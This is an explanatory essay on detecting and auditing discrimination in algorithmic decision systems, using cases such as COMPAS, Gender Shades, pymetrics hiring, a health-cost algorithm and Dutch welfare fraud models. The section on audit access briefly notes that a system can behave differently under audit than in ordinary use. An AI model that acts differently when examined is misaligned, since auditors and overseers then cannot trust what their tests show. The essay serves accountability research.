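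Unequal error rates can also arise without any neglect. Suppose a bank's score divides people into high risk, of whom 60% default, and low risk, of whom 20% default, and these rates are the same in two groups. Half of the first group is high risk, but only a fifth of the second. If the bank refuses everyone at high risk, it refuses 33% of those in the first group who would have repaid, but only 11% in the second. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that when groups differ in how often they default or reoffend, a score that means the same thing for each group cannot also have equal error rates, unless it predicts perfectly. The presumption would therefore fall on careful lenders as well as careless ones, and much would depend on what counts as a good enough justification.

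### Is the box the wrong target?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because people are even harder to examine. They call human cognition "the ultimate 'black box,'" even to ourselves. In one set of experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet persistently denied that the others had influenced them. In another, employers received identical CVs under different names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. This is good evidence of discrimination in general, but it does not show which managers discriminated, and a manager who did may not know it.

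An investigator can learn things from an algorithm that a manager could not tell them, for instance by changing an applicant's postcode and running the model again. Kleinberg and colleagues add that an investigator with access to the training algorithm, as well as the model it produced, can see what the designers told it to predict, which inputs they made available and which past cases they used, and can then work out how much each choice contributes to a disparity. The investigator does not need to read the code, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that reading it would not be enough, because in general the only way to know what an algorithm will do is to run it.

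This is true in practice only if somebody has stored the data and the models, and investigators have the right to experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues say so, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They also exclude systems such as online advertising, which may retrain so quickly that nobody keeps a usable copy. Their argument therefore does little to defend the secret systems that organisations run, but it does show that secrecy and poor records are bigger obstacles to detecting discrimination than complexity is.

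Chander also thinks the human mind is the ultimate black box, and wants transparency about an algorithm's inputs and results instead of its design. Publishing the design may let people game the algorithm or give away trade secrets, and the design may be too complicated for anyone to follow, including its designers. If the bias comes from the data, publishing the design may even help the party that discriminates, because a formula that doesn't include race looks like evidence of innocence. The employer with the 400 weights could show them to a court in its defense. Chander makes an exception for governments, which should generally let people review an algorithm that is a crucial part of a decision about them.

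Chander proposes "algorithmic affirmative action", which means taking race and gender into account when designing a system so that it does not copy existing discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example. If teachers write weaker recommendations for pupils of one race, and those pupils go on to get better college grades than their letters suggest, a model can adjust for this only if its data include race. Barocas and Selbst are more pessimistic, and think the only way to ensure that protected groups suffer no systematic disadvantage is to accept less accurate decisions. These views can both be right, because they fit different cases. The teachers' letters are a bad measurement, so correcting them improves accuracy as well as fairness, but if people with long commutes really do leave their jobs sooner, ignoring commutes makes predictions less accurate.

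Chander's approach requires someone to record which group people belong to and to make the right comparison. An analyst might compare only applicants from the same postcode, which sounds fair, and find no gap between groups A and B, because everyone from X fails and everyone else passes. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes testing whether decisions, human or algorithmic, favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent. This test would expose the postcode rule if people from X were as likely to stay as everyone else. But it needs a trustworthy measure of who is qualified, and prejudiced labels would distort that too. Even when results are enough to show that a model discriminates, they may not be enough to show how to repair it.

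The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin objects that attention to the black box distracts from the institutions that use it. Her objection holds only if much of the harm would remain with the box open, as it did under the American federal sentencing guidelines. Congress created a commission in 1984 to write them, partly because judges were giving similar offenders very different sentences. The commission published a manual, now some 600 pages long, that turns facts about a crime and an offender into a range of sentences. It was an algorithm that anyone could read. Chander recounts that it treated crack cocaine, which was more common among Black drug users, far more harshly than powder cocaine, which was more common among white users. It took 100 times as much powder as crack to trigger the same sentence. This disparity required neither secrecy nor complexity. But publication did allow critics to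 attack the ratio, which they could not have done if it had been hidden in a vendor's software.

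## Tests from outside: systems studied without access

Critics of the federal sentencing guidelines could find the 100-to-1 ratio in a published manual. Anyone who suspects that a secret system discriminates has to study its inputs and outputs instead, which investigators have mostly done in two ways.

One way to test a system without access to it is to submit matched inputs that differ in a single trait and compare the results. The experiment with identical CVs under different names used this method. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that the method supports claims about cause because everything relevant to the job stays the same within each pair. An investigator can test a hiring algorithm in the same way by submitting the CVs to it instead of to an employer.

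The other way is to collect decisions that a system has already made, find out what happened afterwards, and count the mistakes in each group. The investigator needs records of the scores, the outcomes and each person's group, but does not have to submit anything to the system.

These methods can give opposite answers about the same system. One example is the employer that rejects everyone from postcode X, where most of group B lives. If an investigator sends it pairs of CVs that share an address and differ only in a name typical of group A or group B, both CVs in each pair get the same answer and the employer looks fair. A count of real applicants would still show the fourfold gap in pass rates. Matched inputs are good at detecting direct discrimination, but they can miss a proxy unless the investigator varies it. A count shows the proxy's effect but doesn't identify the proxy.

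### The dispute over COMPAS

The American news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, the secret reoffending score made by the company Northpointe. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Machine Bias* that the score was biased against Black defendants.

The reporters could not run made-up defendants through the program, but Florida has strong open-records laws, and the sheriff's office in Broward County gave them the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked whether each was arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as "higher risk". Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150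 were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| New arrest, but a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Higher-risk scores followed by a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The first row gives the false positive rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. The second row gives the false negative rates, which were higher for white defendants, meaning that those who did reoffend were more likely to have a lower-risk score.

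Northpointe replied that its scores were fair because they were equally predictive for both groups, as the third row shows. ProPublica did not dispute that they were equally predictive, and put the share of correct higher-risk scores at about 60% for each group. The two sides used different denominators. Northpointe calculated the share of people with higher-risk scores who had a new arrest, while ProPublica calculated the share of people without a new arrest who had received a higher-risk score. A judge reading a score needs Northpointe's figure, while a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's.

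### Why the two measures conflict

Both sides could be right, just as the bank's score could mean the same thing in two groups and still wrongly refuse more people in one of them. A made-up example with round numbers shows the trade-off in removing the gap. A court uses a score to flag people as likely to reoffend in two groups of 100 people each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
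| People the score flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of reoffenders the score misses | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, because the score wrongly flags 10 of 50 such people in group A (20%) and 4 of 80 in group B (5%).

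Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that ties these quantities together:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the share of the group that reoffends (the base rate), PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the score misses. The FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. Only the first term differs, and it depends on the group, not the score.

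The court could make the false positive rates equal, but it would have to give up something else. If it flagged another 12 people in group B who will not reoffend, that group's false positive rate would rise to 20%, but only half of its flags would be correct. If it instead lowered group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of that group's flags correct, it could flag only about 12 people in the group and would miss 40 of the 50 who reoffend.

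Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for scores that estimate probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
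- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups have the same base rate. It can come close to all three only if it comes close to one of these cases. The theorem holds whatever method produces the scores, so it applies to a secret formula, a public one and a panel of judges.

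In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, any imperfect score whose flags were equally reliable in both groups would have had unequal error rates, and publishing the COMPAS formula would not have changed that.

This does not clear COMPAS, though. The theorem implies that some gap must exist, but not that it must be as large as 45% against 23%, or that it is harmless. Chouldechova shows that unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment when a high score brings a stricter penalty, whereas a high score that brings extra support could be a benefit.

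The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference between the groups is smaller than 12 points, and some flags that look correct only predicted where the police would go. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether something other than the risk score contributes to racial differences in reoffending. Records of scores and arrests cannot show how many offences went unnoticed.

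### What outsiders could not check

ProPublica published its data, which made its mistakes easy to find. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people scored after 1 April 2014 who had no new arrest, because they could not have followed them for a full two years, but had kept those who did have one. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the calculated overall two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%.

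The base rates and the shares of correct flags quoted above are therefore too high. The false positive rates are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so the correction does not change them, and ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Another of its findings has weaker support. The reporters used a regression to adjust for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This adjustment works only if the effect of each factor in the regression is roughly the same as in COMPAS. Age is especially important because, if one group is younger than the other and the regression estimates the effect of age incorrectly, part of that effect can appear as an effect of race.

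In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct how COMPAS uses age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners contains an equation in which risk falls linearly with age. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with hardly any criminal history, for whom little except age counts. If the guide was right, these lowest scores should have formed a straight line, but they formed a curve. Up to about 33, each extra year lowered the general score by 0.056 points, but after 50 by only 0.021. After subtracting this curve, they found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race.

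They accuse ProPublica of assuming a linear relationship with age. This is not quite accurate, since ProPublica's published regression sorts people into three age bands. But those bands treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same, so the regression could still have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race.

The reconstruction is incomplete because Rudin and colleagues had no answers to the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse that feed into the scores. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. They also found that a transparent model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

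Northpointe answered that the equation in its guide was an informal description and that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) object in their reply, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, that the people being scored do not have this access. By their account, Northpointe described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs, which is the imaginary bank's method with a few refinements. If so, COMPAS's opacity is almost entirely subjective.

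Northpointe had shown signs of trying to make its COMPAS model public under a patent. But *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft study for a jail, reports that the weights were still proprietary in January 2026 and that hundreds of American jurisdictions use the tool. A defendant had challenged the secrecy in court in *State v. Loomis*.

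### Faces and advertisements

Investigators who can submit inputs to a system and already know the right answers can test it without waiting for outcomes. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. IBM's program was wrong about 35% of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Neither an overall accuracy figure nor separate figures for men and women would have shown this gap.

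Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to test such programs, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A skewed sample is therefore a likely cause, but these collections were public, and outsiders could not see the companies' own training data.

After the companies released new versions, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. The disparities had shrunk, and overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that public embarrassment leads companies to reduce bias. It is not conclusive, because the comparison group had only two companies, and the three that had already been tested knew what the test involved. Still, those three reduced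 the bias without outsiders having to learn its cause.

Advertising is harder to test because each person sees different ads and nobody sees the whole pattern. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney searched the web for people's names and found that ads hinting at an arrest record appeared more often beside names common among Black Americans. Datta and colleagues (2015) automated this kind of experiment with simulated users whose profiles differed in gender. Their best-known result, summarised in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), is that female profiles received fewer ads for high-paying jobs.

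None of this showed who was responsible. The advertiser might have asked for men, or the platform might have learned that men clicked more often. Ali and colleagues (2019) separated these possibilities by buying job ads on Facebook themselves and keeping the target audience the same. Ads for lumber jobs still went mostly to men, and ads for supermarket cashiers mostly to women. Since the researchers had not asked for this split, Facebook's delivery system must have produced it.

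That narrows down the cause but does not fully identify it. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an ad for science and technology careers that reached fewer women even though its targeting was neutral. They suggested that because other advertisers pay more to reach young women, a system that looks for the cheapest views shows the ad to more men. If they are right, the skew can arise without prejudice in anyone's data, and correcting the training set would not remove it.

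Personalised systems have since become harder to test, because what a person sees can depend on everything they did before. Earlier auditors recruited volunteers or wrote scripts that followed fixed rules. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) replaces them with language-model agents that behave in more varied ways. This makes it easier to test many kinds of user, though no audit could cover every possible history.

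### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of a deployed system. It studies pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other employers. The test is only partly an outside one because pymetrics supplied the data, under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

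Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The company then recommends applicants whose play resembles the employees'. The games contain no obvious information about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it.

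Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But American guidelines apply that rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 10.6% of the positions with enough data, even after correcting for the false positives expected from hundreds of tests. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* estimates that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have advanced if the models had recommended them as often as those of the most favoured group.

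Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for a warehouse job, and the same numbers for a finance job. It recommends 80 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse job, but 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance job. Each group gets 120 recommendations out of 200, so the totals are equal, although Black applicants are only two-thirds as likely as white applicants to be recommended for the finance job.

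A vendor can therefore publish accurate figures that hide the problem. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Outside auditors had also passed the company in 2021, with some qualifications, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents their audit as an example of good accountability. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. That finding may well have been correct, but a model that treats groups equally on the data used to build it can still treat them unequally when different people apply.

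Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, which is more than chance would predict. An employer can't detect this pattern because it sees only its own rejections, and an applicant may not know that the same vendor assessed all ten applications.

Even this study leaves the legal question open. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the figures may not represent all applicants. More importantly, Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict how well people do a job, which is what an employer would rely on to justify a disparity. The results also do not show which features of an applicant's play produced the disparity. Researchers could look for those features if they had the gameplay data and the models, but not if they had only a list of who got through.

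### How much access an audit needs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, meaning permission to submit inputs and see the outputs, should be the minimum for any audit. Such access lets an auditor test a system before it harms anyone, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than fuller access.

Even this minimum would have settled much of the argument about COMPAS. In an afternoon, an investigator could have filled in one questionnaire, varied only the age, and plotted the resulting scores, instead of reconstructing the curve from the lowest scores in Broward County. Northpointe would not have had to reveal any weights, although a determined tester could probably have worked out some of them.

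Black-box tests cover only what auditors think to test, and a system can behave differently under audit than in ordinary use. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also have "white-box" access, meaning they could examine the system's parameters and internal calculations. This allows a more efficient search for inputs that make the system fail, and could also help auditors find a proxy hidden inside a network. They also argue for access to material around the system, such as its documentation, its training data and the developer's own test results.

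An outsider with black-box access could discover that a hiring model penalises people from a particular postcode. They would need material about how the model was developed to find out how well postcodes predicted who would leave the job early, or whether the employer had tried alternatives.

Companies rarely give outsiders access to their internal systems, and the people with the strongest reasons to investigate often have the least money to do so. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) observes that a claimant usually has fewer resources than the developer, little or no access to the system, and sometimes no technical expertise, but must still produce evidence that meets a legal standard.

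## Examinations from inside: systems opened to investigators

The owner of a system can examine it more easily than anyone else, and owners sometimes find bias themselves. Amazon built a program to rank job applicants and trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Arora and Calegari recount that the program began marking down CVs that contained the word "women", and that Amazon had to scrap it. Reuters made this public in October 2018. Cofone and Strandburg treat the episode as an example of deliberate opacity. The cause was easy to understand, since a one-line description of the training data would have been enough to raise suspicion of bias.

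Outsiders need a system's code, trained model and training data to see it as its owner does. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, calls these a "holy trinity", and few people have obtained all three. But even partial access can reveal why a disparity arises, which tests from outside rarely settle.

### A health score that predicted costs

Many American hospitals use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs will receive extra care through special programmes. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. They had about 100,000 yearly risk scores from one academic hospital. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, they also had the data behind the scores, the quantity the designers had told the algorithm to predict, and records of what later happened to the patients.

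The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors about those from the 55th percentile up. The researchers compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help.

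The algorithm predicted patients' costs well. At any score, Black and white patients went on to cost about the same. But Black patients in the United States get less treatment for the same illnesses, so one who costs $5,000 a year is on average sicker than a white patient who costs the same. If the maker had published error rates by race, measured against costs, the product would have looked fair.

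To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups. In the simulation, the Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The maker repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients, found the same bias, and worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted illness. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially* reports that, by one count, the old version missed nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients and the corrected one missed fewer than 8,000.

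A 2026 paper, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, stresses that the original finding came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The maker's own check weakens that objection, at least for this product. It is harder to know whether rival products have the same flaw. Chicago Booth notes that they typically predict cost, but the study named neither the algorithm nor its developer. Eight of the largest health insurers declined to comment on it, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. A patient who read about the study could not tell whether her own hospital used the tool.

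Later researchers have used the case to develop methods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which inputs a model should have when its label is flawed. Adding inputs can make the model worse. Distance from the clinic, for example, might help predict costs because people who live far away go less often, but living far away doesn't make them healthier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a way to compare candidate labels, such as total costs and active chronic conditions, using a sample of only 1,024 patients. A hospital could therefore check for this kind of bias with little data, if it thinks to check and the vendor allows it.

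Congress also asked a federal agency in 2020 to review the use of race in health-care algorithms. One example in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* is a simple formula for kidney function that any doctor could look up. It contained an adjustment implying that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people, which could delay Black patients' access to a transplant. The formula's openness helped critics, and in 2021 American kidney specialists recommended a version without race.

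### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

Over about six years, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of defrauding the state's childcare allowance scheme, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. People often cite it as the standard example of a discriminatory algorithm. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that the designers built racial profiling into the system.

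The best evidence about the Dutch benefits office's algorithm comes from the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which could demand internal records. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision that fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros, describes the "risk classification model" the office used from 2013. This self-learning algorithm scored every application each month using dozens of indicators, and an official checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand. From March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch, and not being Dutch could raise the score in combination with other indicators.

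Nationality matters for the allowance, since foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the office could have used an indicator for lawful residence, which would have been more relevant to entitlement. The authority concluded that the nationality indicator was unnecessary and discriminatory, and the minister did not dispute this.

The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, so a second nationality could not raise the score through this indicator, although news reports at the time, including one from AP (2020), emphasised parents with two nationalities. Officials did look at second nationalities. When they suspected organised fraud, they searched the database, and they requested nationality in all 213 searches between May 2018 and February 2019. In 2014, after a single fraud signal, they had pulled the records of all 6,074 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.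 The authority found nothing in these searches to suggest that nationality helped to detect fraud.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later compared the model with the office's other methods, using records of everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published an account of the results, which are odds ratios. Each is the odds of selection for people of foreign descent divided by the odds for people of Dutch descent, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

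| Process | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Rule for high allowances with high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF, a programme of fraud investigations | 16.10 | cancelled |
| Officials' finding of "intent or gross negligence" | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

If equal numbers of parents in each group had applied, a ratio of 8.39 would mean that about 89 of every 100 people selected were of foreign descent. The model was therefore strongly skewed, but the CAF investigations were more skewed. The model's ratio was also higher in 2014 than in 2018, although the authority could confirm use of the nationality indicator only from 2016 onward. Either the office used it earlier or other indicators acted as proxies. The ratios do not adjust for legitimate differences, such as the size of the allowance, so the Institute spoke only of a presumption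 of discrimination that the office would have to rebut.

The blacklist shows that little of this required machine learning. Boztas (2022) reported in *‘Non-Western appearance’ trigger for tax office fraud listing* that a junior minister had admitted that tax officials put people on the list for extra checks partly because of a "non-Western appearance". Officials particularly targeted young men with expensive cars.

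Most of the victims probably came to the office's attention in some way other than through the model. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent about 7,200 to officials over six years. Even if each had come from a different parent and led to a false accusation, those parents would make up only about a fifth of the victims. The monthly number may have varied, and the true share is unknown.

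The ruin of selected parents also depended on how much the tax office made them repay. A parent who could not account for 10 euros might have to repay 10,000, and a professor of public administration quoted in Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) points out that the law did not oblige the tax office to demand this. The courts still upheld these demands. *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020), van Dam's speech presenting the parliamentary inquiry's report, says that ministers and senior officials could have prevented, reduced or repaired the harm by choosing differently at several points. The report also blamed parliament and the judges, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service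 Provision*, a second inquiry concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens.

Opacity made the injustice harder to correct, and all of it came from choices about secrecy and record-keeping. Amnesty International says that the officials who checked the flagged applications were not told why the model had flagged them, so they could hardly notice that nationality was part of the reason. The data protection authority received its first tip in April 2017 and published its findings in July 2020. The Institute waited five months for its first set of data. It discovered that the office had kept no systematic record of whom it had found guilty of intent or gross negligence, so civil servants had to search the notes in individual files.

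### Rotterdam: a complicated model and its training data

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it and promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to the Pulitzer Center. Each year the city investigated the people with the highest scores, 1,000 on average, and investigators sometimes searched their laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

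Lighthouse Reports and its partners asked governments across Europe for the code, data and documentation of such systems. Rotterdam was the only city among dozens to hand over its model file, after a year of talks. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but accidentally left the underlying data in the charts' source code.

This model also had some intrinsic opacity. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person and built to correct the errors of the trees before it. It had 315 inputs and as many as 4,500 questions, too many for anyone to follow a case through in their head. The journalists could still run it, so they used matched inputs to score everyone in the training data once as a man and once as a woman. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the female version as the male one.

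The journalists also compared real groups without holding other traits equal. Parents were 1.7 times as common among the flagged as in the data overall, but when the journalists changed only parenthood, the figure for people with one child fell to 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share. For gender, the average gap between women and men nearly doubled once everything else was equal, because women's other traits had partly hidden the penalty. An outsider with only a list of scores could have measured just the smaller gap.

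Language had a larger effect. The model flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language indirect discrimination on grounds of origin. Many recipients had the code 0 for one of the language inputs. They were more likely to be flagged, and the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant.

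The training data, which came from past investigations, had obvious defects. Some of the investigations were random, but others were prompted by anonymous tips or by campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and being young raised the score.

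The journalists never obtained the labels that recorded who had broken a rule, so they could not calculate false positive rates or check whether the groups with high scores actually broke the rules more often. They could show what raised a person's score, but not whether it should have. Even so, the case for the model is weak, because the city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a problem in 21 of 100 cases, the model's selections would find one in about 32.

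The city could have known much of this earlier. Its code included a script to test whether certain groups were over-represented among the flagged, but nobody ran it. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that the biases should have been foreseeable from the input categories alone. Government-backed auditors warned in 2021 that some of the data could bias the results and that citizens could not find out whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city stopped using the model that year. It then tried to build a better one but gave up because it could not rule out bias.

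Official disclosure was also unreliable. According to the *Re-examining benefit recipients* entry in the government's Algorithm Register, the algorithm did not process age. Lighthouse Reports had the model file, in which age mattered most, so its account is more credible.

### Amsterdam: a readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. When journalists asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city handed them over at once. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so an analyst can see how each one affects the score. It had only 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and did not use gender, nationality or age. The city consulted its data protection officer, an outside commission and the firm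 Deloitte, and all three approved.

A council that included welfare recipients objected to the experiment. Its objections led the city to remove some inputs, including age, but the council still wanted the experiment stopped. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city first tested the model on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the results for the original version.

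| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

As with COMPAS, which group the model appears biased against depends on the denominator. Dutch applicants fare worse in the third row and non-Dutch applicants in the others. The city chose the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. No input recorded nationality, so the permitted inputs must have carried that information.

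To correct this, the city changed the weight of each past case in training. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to those who had deserved investigation and more weight to those who had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened any link the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and a need to investigate. Most of the gap on the old applications disappeared.

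The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the summer of 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding real problems. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending an estimated 500,000 euros plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

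Lighthouse Reports can explain only part of this failure. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients, so the cutoff was probably too low. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. Some of the change could be chance, because there were so few applications in each group. The readable format was little help because it shows how the model treats an applicant, but not how new applicants differ from old ones or how consistently caseworkers had labelled the old files. The city admitted that those labels were partly subjective.

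The correction also widened the gap in the third row of the table and made the model more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, whom the city had not considered in its analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fixing bias by nationality would not protect narrower groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes.

Still, Amsterdam's openness did some good, because the city measured the bias in a limited trial and outsiders could check its conclusions. The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. When it dropped Smart Check, it went back to these caseworkers. It has promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, one of Smart Check's developers, finds that hard to accept. His complaint is fair, because the city has not yet held its staff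 to the standard it applied to Smart Check.

### Systems simple enough to read

Investigators have also opened systems far simpler than Rotterdam's. For about two decades Dutch municipalities used the *fraudescorekaart*, a scorecard in a spreadsheet that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of possible fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that the scorecard's weights had no sound evidence behind them. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet could have seen that it used gender, but the hundreds of thousands of people it scored had no access to it.

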